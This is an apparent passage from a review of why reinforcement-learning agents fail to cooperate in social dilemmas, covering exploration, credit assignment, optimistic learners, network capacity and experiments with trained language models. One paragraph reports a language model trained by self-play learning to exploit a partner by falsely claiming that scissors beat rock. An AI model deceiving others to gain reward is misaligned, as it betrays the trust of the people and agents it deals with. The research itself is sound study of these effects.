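*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) reports that inequity aversion failed to produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma and that it needs careful tuning. A single round of the game has no delay for inequity aversion to shorten, which could explain such a failure, but the weights alone could also explain it. In the running example, a lone defector is ahead by 4, so its payoff is 4 − 4w, where w is the weight for being ahead. This is less than the 3 it could get by cooperating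 only if w is above 1/4. The weight of 0.05 that worked in the longer games would leave the defector with 3.8.

### Testing credit and temptation separately

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) comes closer to separating the two problems. It removed most of the difficulty of credit assignment by using language models that could work out the payoffs in advance. Each model could either answer a question for a private reward of 0.35, or give up some reward to discover a hazard that threatened another agent and warn it. The second option made the team succeed and was better for the group, but the model received only a share of the team's reward. Malenfant calculates that a purely selfish agent should choose the second option only if its share is greater than 0.35 plus the amount it gives up. If it gives up 0.1, it needs a share of more than 45%.

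OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule closely. It never paid when its share was just below the threshold and always paid when its share was just above. By contrast, Anthropic's Fable 5 paid in 98% of the cases where doing so reduced its own payoff, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. These models didn't learn the game by trial and error, so they are not a direct test of independent learners, but they show that an agent can know exactly what a helpful act would bring and still refuse because its own share is too small.

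Malenfant and Richards (2025) tested the reverse case in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Two agents on a small map each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent gets a small immediate reward for opening its own door, and both agents get a larger reward if both doors open. To earn the larger reward, the first agent to use the key has to drop it for the other. It gains nothing by keeping the key, but the reward for dropping it comes only after the other agent finds and uses it. If more agents shared the key, the expected delay would grow in proportion to their number.

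Agents trained with about nine standard methods all ended up opening both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Several of these methods were designed to solve credit assignment in teams. Some agents still learned to open their own doors, so they had picked up the part of the task that rewarded them immediately and lost the part that helped the other agent. They gained nothing by keeping the key, although their behavior looks selfish.

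Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't solve the problem. Malenfant and Richards then gave each agent a record of its own last action. Because the agents' networks already had memory, the agents could now connect an earlier decision to drop the key with the reward that followed. This record was enough for agents that used a basic policy-gradient method to learn to share the key, with no change to their rewards. They opened both doors much more often than random agents, although their success varied widely. Agents that used PPO or the team methods still failed.

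## Exploration and the rarity of joint cooperation

In the key-sharing game, agents that moved at random sometimes opened both doors, so learners had a few successes to learn from. Many cooperative tasks are harder to complete by accident. If several agents have to do the right thing at the same moment, random exploration may almost never produce a success. Learners may also come across cooperation often and still drop it, because it usually fails while their partners are exploring. Both problems favour whatever an agent can do alone, which in a social dilemma is often to defect.

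### Completing a joint manoeuvre by accident

Suppose an agent has 8 actions and a manoeuvre takes 3 exact steps. An agent acting at random gets each step right one time in 8, so it completes the manoeuvre once in 8³ = 512 tries. If a reward requires two agents to complete their manoeuvres together, they succeed once in 512² = 262,144 tries. Three agents succeed once in about 134 million.

In an episode of 1,000 steps, the manoeuvre can begin at almost any step. A single random agent completes it about twice per episode, while two random agents complete it together about once in 263 episodes. If the selfish alternative is just as long but needs only one agent, a learner gets about 500 rewarded examples of it for each one of the joint version.

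An early habit of defecting can make joint cooperation a million times rarer. With ε at 0.1, an agent that has learned to do something else takes each required action only one time in 80, so it completes the manoeuvre once in 512,000 tries, and a pair does so once in 262 billion.

Coordination is usually easier than this in real games. If either agent could start up to ten steps before or after the other, a random pair would succeed about 21 times as often. Some games also reward partial progress. But exploration is still difficult with many agents. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that ten agents on a 20 × 20 grid can be in about 10²⁶ states, with about a million combinations of moves in each. They therefore limited their experiments with many agents to games whose rewards guide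 learners towards success.

Exploration also disrupts manoeuvres that agents have already learned. With ε at 0.1, two fully trained agents get all six of their steps right only 58% of the time. The chance that at least one of n agents is exploring at a given step is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten. A learner may then treat its own correct action as the cause of a failure that came from its partner's random move.

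### Cooperation that pays only if the partner cooperates

In the stag hunt, cooperating takes a single move, so random agents try it constantly. Let x be the probability that the partner cooperates. With the payoffs given earlier, hunting the stag is worth 4x on average and hunting the hare is worth 3x + (1 − x), or 1 + 2x. The stag is the better choice only if x is above 1/2. For any stag hunt, the condition is

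$$x > \frac{P-S}{(P-S)+(R-T)}$$

The numerator is fear, and R − T is the gain from cooperating with a cooperator. Both equal 1 in the earlier example, so a partner that moves at random is exactly at the threshold.

A small change in the payoffs is enough to make learners favour the hare. Christianos and colleagues use a stag hunt in which two hare hunters get 2 each instead of 1, which raises fear to 2 and the threshold to 2/3. Against a random partner, hunting the stag pays 2 on average and hunting the hare pays 2.5, so a policy-gradient learner starts to hunt hares more often. This makes the stag less rewarding for its partner, which also shifts towards the hare, and each learner's shift reinforces the other's.

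Game theorists would call the hare the risk-dominant choice here. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a partner that picks at random. A learner's partner does pick at random at the start of training, so learners tend to move first towards the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if the other equilibrium would give both of them a higher reward.

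Exploration can have the same effect long after the start. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) analyses a stag hunt in which two stag hunters get 4 each, a lone stag hunter gets 1, and a hare hunter always gets 3. One agent at a time reconsiders its action. It usually picks the better reply to its partner's current action but sometimes makes a mistake, and mistakes that would lower its payoff more are less likely.

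With a lot of noise, both agents hunt the stag 26% of the time and both hunt the hare 43% of the time. With less noise, the figures are 12% and 85%. With very little noise, both hunt the hare 99.995% of the time. An agent that switches alone loses 1 if both were hunting the stag and 2 if both were hunting the hare. As noise falls, both mistakes become rarer, but the one that loses 2 becomes rarer much faster, so the agents switch away from the stag far more often than from the hare.

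Garrido-Merchán concludes that more data or a larger network will not solve this problem. That is true of agents that keep exploring at a fixed rate for a very long time, but in an ordinary training run, exploration usually declines and then training stops. When agents explore little, either mistake may be so rare that they stay wherever they first settled, which makes the early comparison with a random partner more important.

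### The Climb Game

The problem is more severe in the Climb Game, a standard test in which two agents always receive the same reward. The table shows the version used in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2019).

| Agent 1's action | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C | Average if agent 2 picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
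| A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |

The best outcome is 11, when both agents play A. But A is the worst action for agent 1 on average, because it brings −30 whenever agent 2 plays B. Agent 2 averages −6.3 from A, −7.7 from B and 3.7 from C. Both agents therefore learn to play C, which earns them 5.

If the agents continue to explore a little, agent 1 finds that B earns 6 when agent 2 plays C. Once agent 1 has switched to B, agent 2 can raise the reward to 7 by playing B as well. The agents then stop improving, because they get −30 if only one of them switches to A. They would both have to switch to A at the same time to get 11.

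The amount of exploration affects each of these steps differently. Suppose each agent picks a random action with probability ε. Agent 1 gains by switching from C to B only if ε is below 0.12, and agent 2 gains by following only if ε is below about 0.08. If both agents started by playing A, neither would gain by switching as long as ε stayed below about 0.52. (These thresholds are calculated from the payoff table.) Moderate exploration is therefore compatible with the best outcome. The agents miss it because heavy exploration at the start teaches both of them to avoid A, and reducing exploration later doesn't bring them back to it.

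The outcome in which both agents play A is what Palmer and colleagues call a shadowed equilibrium. A better equilibrium is shadowed by a safer one when an agent that changes its action alone can cause a worse result from the better equilibrium than from the safer one. Such a change can bring −30 when both play A, but no worse than 0 when both play C.

Giving agents more information during training doesn't necessarily help. Christianos and colleagues tested two policy-gradient methods that use information about all agents to estimate future rewards. Both settled on a suboptimal joint action in two- and three-agent versions of the Climb Game. The estimates still reflected partners' current behavior, which was close to random early in training.

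### Paying less attention to bad outcomes

One remedy is for each agent to assume that a bad outcome was probably its partner's fault. In the simplest version, an agent judges each action by the highest reward that action has ever produced. Agent 1 in the Climb Game would then value A at 11, B at 7 and C at 5, and choose A.

A hysteretic learner is a milder version with two learning rates, a normal one for rewards that are better than expected and a lower one for rewards that are worse. A lenient learner ignores many worse-than-expected rewards at first, but fewer as it gains experience with an action. The table compares the values that an ordinary learner and a hysteretic one would settle on with a random partner, calculated for small learning rates. The hysteretic learner's lower rate is a tenth of its normal rate.

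| Game | Action | Ordinary learner | Hysteretic learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb Game (agent 1) | A | −6.3 | 6.7 |
| | B | −5.7 | 4.8 |
| | C | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Stag hunt (Christianos and colleagues) | Stag | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| | Hare | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| | Defect | 2.5 | 3.7 |

An optimistic agent overlooks its partner's bad moves. This reverses its preference in the Climb Game and the stag hunt, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where it raises the values of cooperating and defecting equally, so defecting remains worth exactly 1 more.

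However, an optimistic agent can mistake a lucky reward for successful cooperation, as Lyu and Amato (2020) explain in *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In one variant of the Climb Game, two agents that both play B get either 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an agent that remembers only the best reward now prefers B to A.

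Palmer and colleagues tested these methods in a longer game, in which two agents each pick up a tool and then put out a fire together. Its rewards follow the pattern of the Climb Game, with a milder penalty. When the rewards were predictable, hysteretic agents that learned from worse-than-expected results at 0.9 times the normal rate drifted towards the safest tool, while those that learned from them at half the normal rate could overcome this tendency. When the rewards were partly random, the more optimistic hysteretic agents chose worse tools more often. Lenient agents coped better, but they struggled when rewards were fully random and they couldn't see each other choose.

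The less optimistic hysteretic agents reached the best outcome in many runs when they could see which tool their partner had taken, but in only two runs when they couldn't. An agent that sees its partner's choice can respond to it, so the two no longer have to pick the same risky action by luck.

Christianos and colleagues took optimism further. Each of their agents estimates a value for every combination of actions and assumes that the others will do whatever is best for it, so the stag is worth 4 and the hare 3 from the beginning. The method found the best outcome in every version of the Climb Game they tried. In another game, two agents had to push a boulder together and received a penalty for pushing alone. Agents using this method lost reward during the first half of training because they kept trying to push together, but they eventually outperformed all the others. The method is intended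 for games in which the same outcome is best for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent using it would expect its partner to cooperate and would defect to earn 4 instead of 3.

Coordination failures can do much less harm when no partner's mistake brings a large penalty. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026), agents maintained a system with four components and shared all the costs. When the system needed every component to work, the agents' policies cost on average only 0.3% more than a nearly optimal central plan. When one working component was enough, the value of a repair depended more on what the other agents were doing, and the average loss rose to 10.3%. Learning separately did make the results worse, but the loss was far from the near-total loss of cooperation in many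 social dilemmas.

### What is rare in the prisoner's dilemma

Neither kind of exploration failure explains why agents defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Untrained agents each cooperate in half of their moves and both cooperate in a quarter of rounds, so they experience mutual cooperation often. They give it up because defecting earns more. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium in this game, so the concept of a shadowed equilibrium doesn't apply to it.

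When the game is repeated, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, but only if both agents respond to what the other does. Pairs of reciprocating policies are rare at the start, even though cooperative moves are not. An agent that moves at random will match tit-for-tat's replies for ten moves in a row only once in 1,024 times, and two agents will both do so about once in a million. Even when agents start with random reactive strategies, both are responsive enough in only about one pair in twenty, as calculated earlier.

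A learner can learn the value of each reply separately, so it doesn't have to stumble on ten correct replies in a row. But as long as its partner is unresponsive, each cooperative reply in tit-for-tat earns less than defecting would. More exploration produces more random moves, but it doesn't make either agent's moves depend more on the other's. As explained earlier, it makes a reciprocating agent less responsive.

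Cooperation becomes rare once both agents have learned to defect. If they explore with ε = 0.1, choosing at random between the two moves when they do, each cooperates in 5% of rounds, and both cooperate in only one round in 400. Exploration still gives them some examples of cooperation, but hardly any that last for more than one round.

### When exploration helps and when it hurts

Two studies from January 2026 reached apparently opposite conclusions about exploration. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* that moderate exploration can free learners from mutual defection. Weng and Lee (2026) found in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that cooperation falls as exploration increases. The studies differ in the game, the learners and the meaning of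 "exploration".

Geng and colleagues studied two agents in a prisoner's dilemma with b = 5 and c = 1. If either agent defects, the environment becomes degraded, and neither earns anything until it recovers. The chance of recovery is 5% per step, whatever the agents do. Each agent learns by an actor-critic method and receives a bonus for keeping its policy random. The bonus pulls both actions towards equal probability, more strongly when the agent strongly prefers one of them.

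In this game, an agent's cooperation matters even if its partner never responds to it. Let V be the value of being in the good state. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.9, keeping the environment in the good state is worth about 0.62V more than letting it degrade. An agent can do this only if its partner also cooperates, which happens with probability x, so cooperating pays if

$$0.62\,x\,V > c$$

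Defecting is better if both agents cooperate less than about 48% of the time. If both cooperate half the time, V is about 3.5 and the left side is about 1.1, slightly more than the 1 lost by cooperating. If both always cooperate, V is 40 and cooperating is far better.

The table shows where the agents end up with different sizes of bonus. The percentages are a calculation from the model's equations.

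| Strength of the exploration bonus | How often the agents end up cooperating |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 13% of the time or almost always, depending on how they start |
| 1.5 | Almost always |
| 3 | About 52% of the time or almost always, depending on how they start |
| 5.5 | About 51% of the time |

With a weak exploration bonus, agents that start out defecting keep defecting. A moderate bonus pulls them towards cooperating half the time, which is just enough to make cooperation worthwhile. The good state then lasts longer, which makes cooperation more valuable, and the agents move on to full cooperation. With a very strong bonus, they behave almost randomly.

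Exploration helps here because a partner who plays randomly cooperates slightly more often than is needed for cooperation to pay. Exploration would not be enough in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating never pays if the partner does not respond to what the agent does. The equations assume that each agent has accurate estimates of its future rewards and can cooperate by choosing a single action. Geng and colleagues point out that when cooperation takes a coordinated sequence of actions, making individual actions more random may not help agents try it and may disrupt it.

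Weng and Lee instead placed 900 agents on a grid, where each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. The agents shared and jointly trained one neural network, so they were not strictly independent learners. Mutual cooperation gave a reward of 1 and mutual defection 0, while greed and fear had equal values between 0.1 and 0.4. Agents explored a lot at first and then gradually less. After 95,000 steps, the researchers stopped training and measured cooperation with the same low level of randomness in every population.

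Populations that explored little during training cooperated at a high rate even when the temptation to defect was strong. More exploration led to less cooperation, especially with harsher payoffs. Every population had the same randomness in the final test, so the difference must come from what the network had learned. With more exploration, its learned values for cooperating and defecting were closer together. An agent whose learned values were equal would choose at random in the final test, so some of the lost cooperation may reflect indifference more than a preference for defecting.

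Weng and Lee attribute the collapse to the shared network, which has to learn from agents in many different situations. When they divided the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, cooperation partly recovered at high levels of exploration. However, the grouped agents cooperated much less overall. Weng and Lee set the threshold for collapse at 15% cooperation for these agents, compared with 55% for those sharing one network. Sharing may therefore make cooperation more sensitive to exploration but also more common, perhaps because when a shared network learns to cooperate, an agent's partners learn it too.

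There is better evidence that the agents lacked information they needed. When Weng and Lee added the current level of exploration and the progress of training to each agent's input, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased. Without this information, an agent cannot tell whether a neighbour cooperated as part of a stable pattern or at random. How the agents were connected also mattered. On a "small-world" network, which adds some long-distance links, cooperation was low at every level of exploration.

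In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 40,000 agents on a grid had separate Q-values and saw only their own last move. Cooperation was most vulnerable at intermediate rates of exploration, the range that worked best in Geng and colleagues' study. The method of measurement may explain part of this, because the agents were still exploring when Li and colleagues measured cooperation. Agents that always explore cooperate half the time by chance, so measured cooperation can be higher at very high exploration rates even if the agents have learned nothing.

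Li and colleagues' agents also cooperated more when those with worse reputations than their neighbours explored more and those with better reputations explored less. Trying something else can benefit an agent that mostly defects, but it can only damage the good record of one that mostly cooperates. The overall amount of exploration therefore matters less than whether it interrupts defection or cooperation.

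### Language models that already cooperate at the start

Pretrained language models offer a useful test, because they don't start with random actions. If agents defect mainly because random exploration fails to find cooperation, models that already cooperate should be able to build on it. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, on three games of ten rounds each:

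- **Iterated prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The researchers called the moves A and B and didn't name the game, so that models would be less likely to rely on what they had read about it.
- **Split No-Comm.** Two players divide hats, books and balls that may be worth more to one of them than to the other. Each player knows both players' values and proposes how many of each item to keep. If they claim too much, the game divides the items in proportion to their claims.
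- **Trust-and-Split.** Two players divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, depending on private hands of rock, paper or scissors. The players exchange messages before making their claims.

The models learned through GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares the reward from each game with the average from similar games. Each model played against itself, and each player's updates used only that player's own reward. All the models learned to play greedily in all three games. In Split No-Comm, they claimed as much as possible of every item, even those worth little to them. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins.

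The models reached this result in different ways. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's average reward started above the level for greedy play and then gradually fell. In the other two games, the Qwen models' average reward briefly rose above the greedy level before collapsing, while Llama's and Gemma's started low and moved directly to that level.

The reward curves for the prisoner's dilemma show that cooperative moves were common from the start, so a lack of examples can't explain why training removed them. The high starting rewards don't prove that the models were reciprocating, because two players choosing at random would average 2.25 per round, compared with 1 for greedy players.

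The brief rise in Trust-and-Split is more informative. If both players claim everything, each gets five coins per round, worth 27.5 on average. Random claims can't beat this because they don't direct more coins to the player who values them more. The Qwen models briefly earned more than 27.5, so they must have been giving up coins that were worth more to the other player. This was a form of joint cooperation, which they lost with further training.

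Changing the reward while keeping the learning method the same gives stronger evidence. When Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on the sum of both players' rewards in Trust-and-Split, it earned 49.9 per round, almost the maximum of 50. The model could therefore find and carry out the cooperative policy with the exploration it already had. It played greedily when trained on its own reward because that reward reinforced greedy play. Training on the summed reward did not make the model reciprocate, though. It earned only 17.5 against greedy models, which earned 50.6.

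Piche and colleagues also produced cooperation without adding up the rewards, using Advantage Alignment, a method related to LOLA. The method reinforces actions that benefit an agent's partner if the agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that harm the partner if it has done worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way averaged 2.96 per round. When the researchers removed only the term that does this, the average fell to exactly 1 in all three runs. Even with the term, two of eight runs typically ended in greedy play.

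The partner's behaviour also affected what a new model learned under ordinary GRPO. The new model learned to cooperate when trained against a frozen agent that had been trained with Advantage Alignment. When the frozen partner was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to use little reasoning, the new model learned to exploit it, sometimes by falsely insisting that scissors beat rock.

These experiments count against rare exploration as the main explanation for greedy play in the Qwen models. It is a more plausible explanation for the Llama and Gemma models, which never rose above the greedy level in the two splitting games and may not have found cooperation there. Rare exploration may also explain why reciprocity didn't develop in the prisoner's dilemma. An untrained model played much like tit-for-tat when Piche and colleagues told it to, so it could follow a reciprocal strategy, but ordinary training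 on its own reward didn't lead it to one.

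## Policy complexity and network capacity

An agent gets no reward from a policy until its network can carry that policy out. Some policies are harder to learn than others. For example, hitting a moving rival with a beam is harder than walking to the nearest apple. If agents learn simpler policies first, then whether they discover defection or cooperation first should depend on which is easier in that game.

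The idea that network capacity affects cooperation goes back to the study in which Leibo and colleagues defined sequential social dilemmas. They found that a larger neural network made agents more aggressive in the game Gathering and more cooperative in the game Wolfpack.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a fixed number of steps. An agent can also fire a beam in the direction it is facing, and an agent hit twice is removed from the game for a set time. Hits don't change either agent's reward, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition while the other agent is gone.

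Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long an agent stayed out after being hit. They trained agents for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. They measured aggression as the number of times an agent fired divided by the time both agents were in the game. Agents fired more when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the other agent for longer. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, an agent gained nothing by removing the other.

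In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, receives a reward. Each wolf earns more when both are in range than when only one is. The researchers measured lone hunting as 2 minus the average number of wolves per capture, which equals the fraction of captures made alone. For example, if 70% of captures are solitary, the average is 1.3 wolves and the score is 0.7.

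A higher team reward and a larger capture radius both reduced lone hunting. However, a larger radius also makes it more likely that the second wolf is in range by chance, so part of its effect may not reflect a change in how the wolves hunted. Wolves that cooperated either found each other and then went after the prey together, or found the prey first and waited for their partner.

Each agent had its own neural network, a deep Q-network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The network received a colour image covering 16 by 21 squares and produced a Q-value for each of eight actions. These dimensions imply about 34,000 adjustable weights. The network had no memory of earlier steps, so an agent could respond to a rival it could see but couldn't retaliate for something that happened 50 steps earlier.

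To classify the dilemma in each game, the researchers took cooperative policies from the settings that produced the least defection and defecting policies from those that produced the most, then used them to calculate payoff tables as described earlier. Most versions of Gathering that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Agents had reason to defect out of greed, because an aggressive agent could remove a peaceful rival and take all the apples. They also had reason to defect out of fear, because two aggressive agents took turns removing each other and each got some time alone, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one got none.

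Some versions of Wolfpack were also prisoner's dilemmas. Others were stag hunts, and others were games of chicken, in which a player gains by defecting on a cooperator but does worst when both defect.

### Why a larger network had opposite effects

Leibo and colleagues repeated the training with two network sizes. The table summarises the results and their explanation.

| Game | Easier policy | Harder policy | Effect of the larger network |
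|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Collecting apples peacefully (cooperation) | Aiming at the rival (defection) | More defection |
| Wolfpack | Hunting alone (defection) | Hunting together (cooperation) | Less defection |

DeepMind's summary *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) reports that the larger network was more aggressive in Gathering at every level of scarcity.

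In Gathering, an agent that only collects apples can almost ignore its rival. To remove the rival, it has to line up with a moving target and hit it twice, so its network has to respond to the rival's position as well as to the apples. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter needs to respond only to the prey. A wolf that hunts with a partner also has to respond to the partner's position, and hold back if the partner is too far away.

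A payoff table leaves out how hard each policy is to learn, so cooperation can be easier to learn in one prisoner's dilemma and defection in another. Leibo and colleagues therefore expected cooperation to be the "default" behaviour in games like Gathering and defection to be the default in games like Wolfpack. They added that the most efficient form of peaceful gathering may require coordination too, since both agents waste time if they head for the same apple. The easy policy in Gathering is therefore an adequate form of cooperation, but the best form may be harder to learn.

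### Patience and stored experience

In both games, agents with a higher discount factor γ defected more. This seems odd because cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma needs a high γ. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering, the reward for aggression is delayed, because an agent must spend time removing its rival before it can collect more apples.

Suppose two agents that share the apples collect 0.1 each per step, and an agent on its own collects 0.2. Removing the rival takes 10 steps, during which the agent collects nothing, and then gives it 25 steps alone. With γ = 0.99, the agent's discounted loss while aiming is 0.96 apples, and its discounted extra gain afterwards is 2.01. With γ = 0.9, the loss is 0.65 and the gain only 0.32. Attacking is therefore worthwhile only for the more patient agent, the one with γ = 0.99. In the experiment, even patient agents stayed peaceful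 when apples were very abundant, as they should if attacking brings no later gain. Patience therefore favours whichever policy brings more reward later, which in the iterated prisoner's dilemma is cooperation.

The result in Wolfpack is harder to explain, and Leibo and colleagues gave no reason for it. A simple calculation suggests the opposite result. Suppose a wolf has reached the prey, its partner will arrive in 10 steps, and finding the next prey takes 50 steps. With γ = 0.99, waiting is worthwhile if the team reward is more than about 1.3 times the lone reward. With γ = 0.9, it has to be about 2.9 times as large. Wolves with a higher γ should therefore be more willing to wait. A higher γ may have made the values harder to learn, because they included more distant rewards that depended on a partner whose behaviour was changing. That might have made the wolves less likely to learn the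 more difficult policy, but the experiment didn't test this.

The researchers also changed how much past experience an agent learned from. By default, each agent stored its last 100,000 steps. Agents that stored a million steps defected less in both games. In Wolfpack, more experience with the partner gave the wolves more chance to learn to coordinate. Leibo and colleagues argue that in Gathering, the extra experience helped agents learn to dodge the beam more than it helped them learn to aim it.

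Gathering complicates the explanation based on policy complexity, because dodging, like aiming, requires an agent to respond to its rival. A larger network increased aggression in this game, but a larger store of experience reduced it, so more resources for learning did not always favour the policy that seemed harder.

### How well the explanation holds up

The experiment tested only two network sizes, so it can't show whether the effect continues, levels off or reverses as networks grow. Leibo and colleagues also inferred each policy's complexity from the game's rules. They could have measured it by training networks of several sizes to copy the trained policies and finding the smallest network that could copy each one.

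Another plausible explanation for the results is that a larger network may be better at finding whatever earns the most reward. That is often aggression when apples are scarce, and hunting together when the team reward in Wolfpack is high. The comparison covered a range of scarcity levels and team rewards in two games with different payoffs, so differences in incentives could account for some of the contrast. A game in which the harder policy earned less would help to separate the two explanations. If agents with larger networks still learned the harder policy there, being better at finding reward couldn't be the reason.

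The measure of aggression is also imperfect because it counts shots, not hits. An untrained agent that chooses among its eight actions at random fires on one step in eight without aiming. The explanation depends on larger networks aiming better, and measuring hits per shot would test this more directly.

Results from the end of training are weak evidence about the order of learning. A larger network could end up more aggressive whether it learned to collect apples before attacking or learned both together. Leibo and colleagues reported that differences in how often agents fired appeared quite early in training and mostly persisted, and that any later change was almost always an increase. The later increases fit the idea that peaceful gathering comes first, but the early differences suggest that agents in harsh settings became aggressive quickly.

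The harvesters that Perolat and colleagues trained provide clearer evidence of the order in which agents learn behaviors. They first learned not to use their beam and only later learned to attack rivals. But attacks brought no benefit while apples were plentiful, so incentives explain this order at least as well as the difficulty of aiming does.

### A cooperative policy that takes longer to learn

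*Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity* (Bakker, Everett and colleagues, 2021) followed the order of learning in more detail. In its game, Supply Chain, items move past four processing centres, each belonging to one agent. An agent earns a reward of 1 for every item it processes by standing at its own centre. Each time it processes an item, its centre has a 25% chance of breaking down, which blocks the chain until two agents stand at the centre to repair it. Helping to repair another agent's centre takes time that the helper could have spent processing items.

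The researchers describe four phases in a typical run:

1. For about 20 million steps, agents learned to move around and process items, and helped only occasionally.
2. By about 40 million steps, the second agent was regularly helping the first, because items had to pass the first centre to reach its own.
3. By about 120 million steps, the first agent had learned to return the help. The second agent gained nothing from repairing the first centre if its own was broken, so it helped only when its own centre was working.
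4. After that, the third and fourth agents began to help each other too.

To check that the help was conditional, Bakker and colleagues replaced the third agent with one that had never learned to help, because broken centres quickly repaired themselves where it had trained. The fourth agent stopped helping it.

Bakker and colleagues say that helping took longer to learn because it is a more complex behaviour than processing items and benefits the helper only indirectly. The experiment doesn't separate these two reasons. An indirect reward makes credit assignment harder even if the action is simple. The timings also come from individual runs. The average over eight runs showed no clear phases, because agents discovered each new behaviour at different times in different runs.

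In another of their experiments, agents learned to help each other when the researchers assigned them to a random centre in each episode, but not when they always had the same one. This is evidence against a simple link between complexity and cooperation. An agent that stays in one position has less to learn, so it should have learned to cooperate more easily if difficulty were the main obstacle. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the agents with fixed positions settled for the small reward from standing at their own centres, while experience in several roles helped the others discover the benefits of helping.

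### Reciprocity and unconditional defection

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the two moves are equally easy, but some strategies are more complex than others. One measure of a strategy's complexity is the number of internal states a simple machine needs to play it. Always-defect needs one state, because it always does the same thing. Tit-for-tat needs two, one for each of the partner's possible last moves. Garrido-Merchán points out that an experiment comparing agents with and without memory is comparing the strategies available to them, since agents without memory can't retaliate. A difference in cooperation between the two therefore doesn't show that one kind of agent learns better.

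Always defect and always cooperate each need only one state, so the payoffs rather than simplicity explain why learners prefer always defect. Simplicity may still help explain why reciprocity takes longer to appear than either unconditional strategy.

The way neural networks share information between situations may explain why agents discover defection first. Suppose a very small network computes an agent's preference for cooperating as m + wy, where y is 1 if the partner just cooperated and 0 if it defected. The agent is more likely to cooperate than to defect when m + wy is positive. To always defect, the agent needs only a very negative m, with w near 0. To play tit-for-tat, it needs a negative m and a w large enough to make m + w positive.

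Against a partner that moves at random, defecting earns 1 more after either move. A policy-gradient learner therefore lowers m whatever the partner just did, and it lowers w after the partner cooperates. If both start at 0, the agent's preference for cooperating at first falls twice as fast after a defection, and three times as fast after cooperation, as it would if the agent learned about the two situations separately. What it learns in one situation carries over to the other, which makes an unconditional policy quick to learn. To reciprocate later, the agent has to raise w far enough to outweigh m while keeping m negative. (This is a calculation for an illustrative network. Larger networks share information in more complicated ways.)

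Limited capacity can't be the general cause of early defection, because agents that store their values in a table also defect first. Tit-for-tat takes as many table entries as always defect, and what an agent learns in one situation doesn't directly change its values in another. The agents that Russell and colleagues trained stored their values this way, and they still learned to defect long before they learned to reciprocate.

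The amount of memory a strategy needs doesn't determine how easily agents learn it either. Pavlov, grim trigger and tit-for-tat all need one round of memory. When Geng and colleagues trained tabular agents in the repeated game, the agents reliably learned Pavlov, even though always defect was also stable. Their analysis shows that grim trigger becomes unstable when γ is high and exploration is low. Mutual tit-for-tat is never a stable equilibrium for these learners because, as explained earlier, the best reply to tit-for-tat is an unconditional strategy.

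Cooperation can also be as simple as defection if the environment responds to an agent's actions as a reciprocating partner would. Geng and colleagues studied a game in which cooperation brings the partner a larger benefit in a good state than in a degraded one. Any defection leads to the degraded state, and mutual cooperation leads to the good one. Cooperating in both states is stable if the discount factor γ is greater than the cost of cooperating, c, divided by the difference between the two benefits. If c = 1 and the benefits are 3 and 1.5, γ has to be above 2/3. An agent can follow this policy without remembering anything about its partner. In the simulations, agents that started out defecting learned it consistently.

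### Later experiments on network size

Few later experiments have varied network size in a social dilemma, and some did so only to choose which size to use. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) compared networks of 64 and 128 nodes and used the larger one because its results were more consistent between runs. Anastassacos and colleagues had chosen 256 hidden units for a similar reason. Choosing a size this way makes results easier to interpret, but it hides any effect of size on the order in which agents learn to defect and cooperate.

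Weng and Lee made a more useful comparison in their prisoner's dilemma on a grid. Populations with larger hidden layers cooperated more when there was little exploration during training, but with a lot of exploration, every size ended at a similarly low level of cooperation. Storing more experience also increased cooperation when exploration was low, in line with the results from Gathering and Wolfpack.

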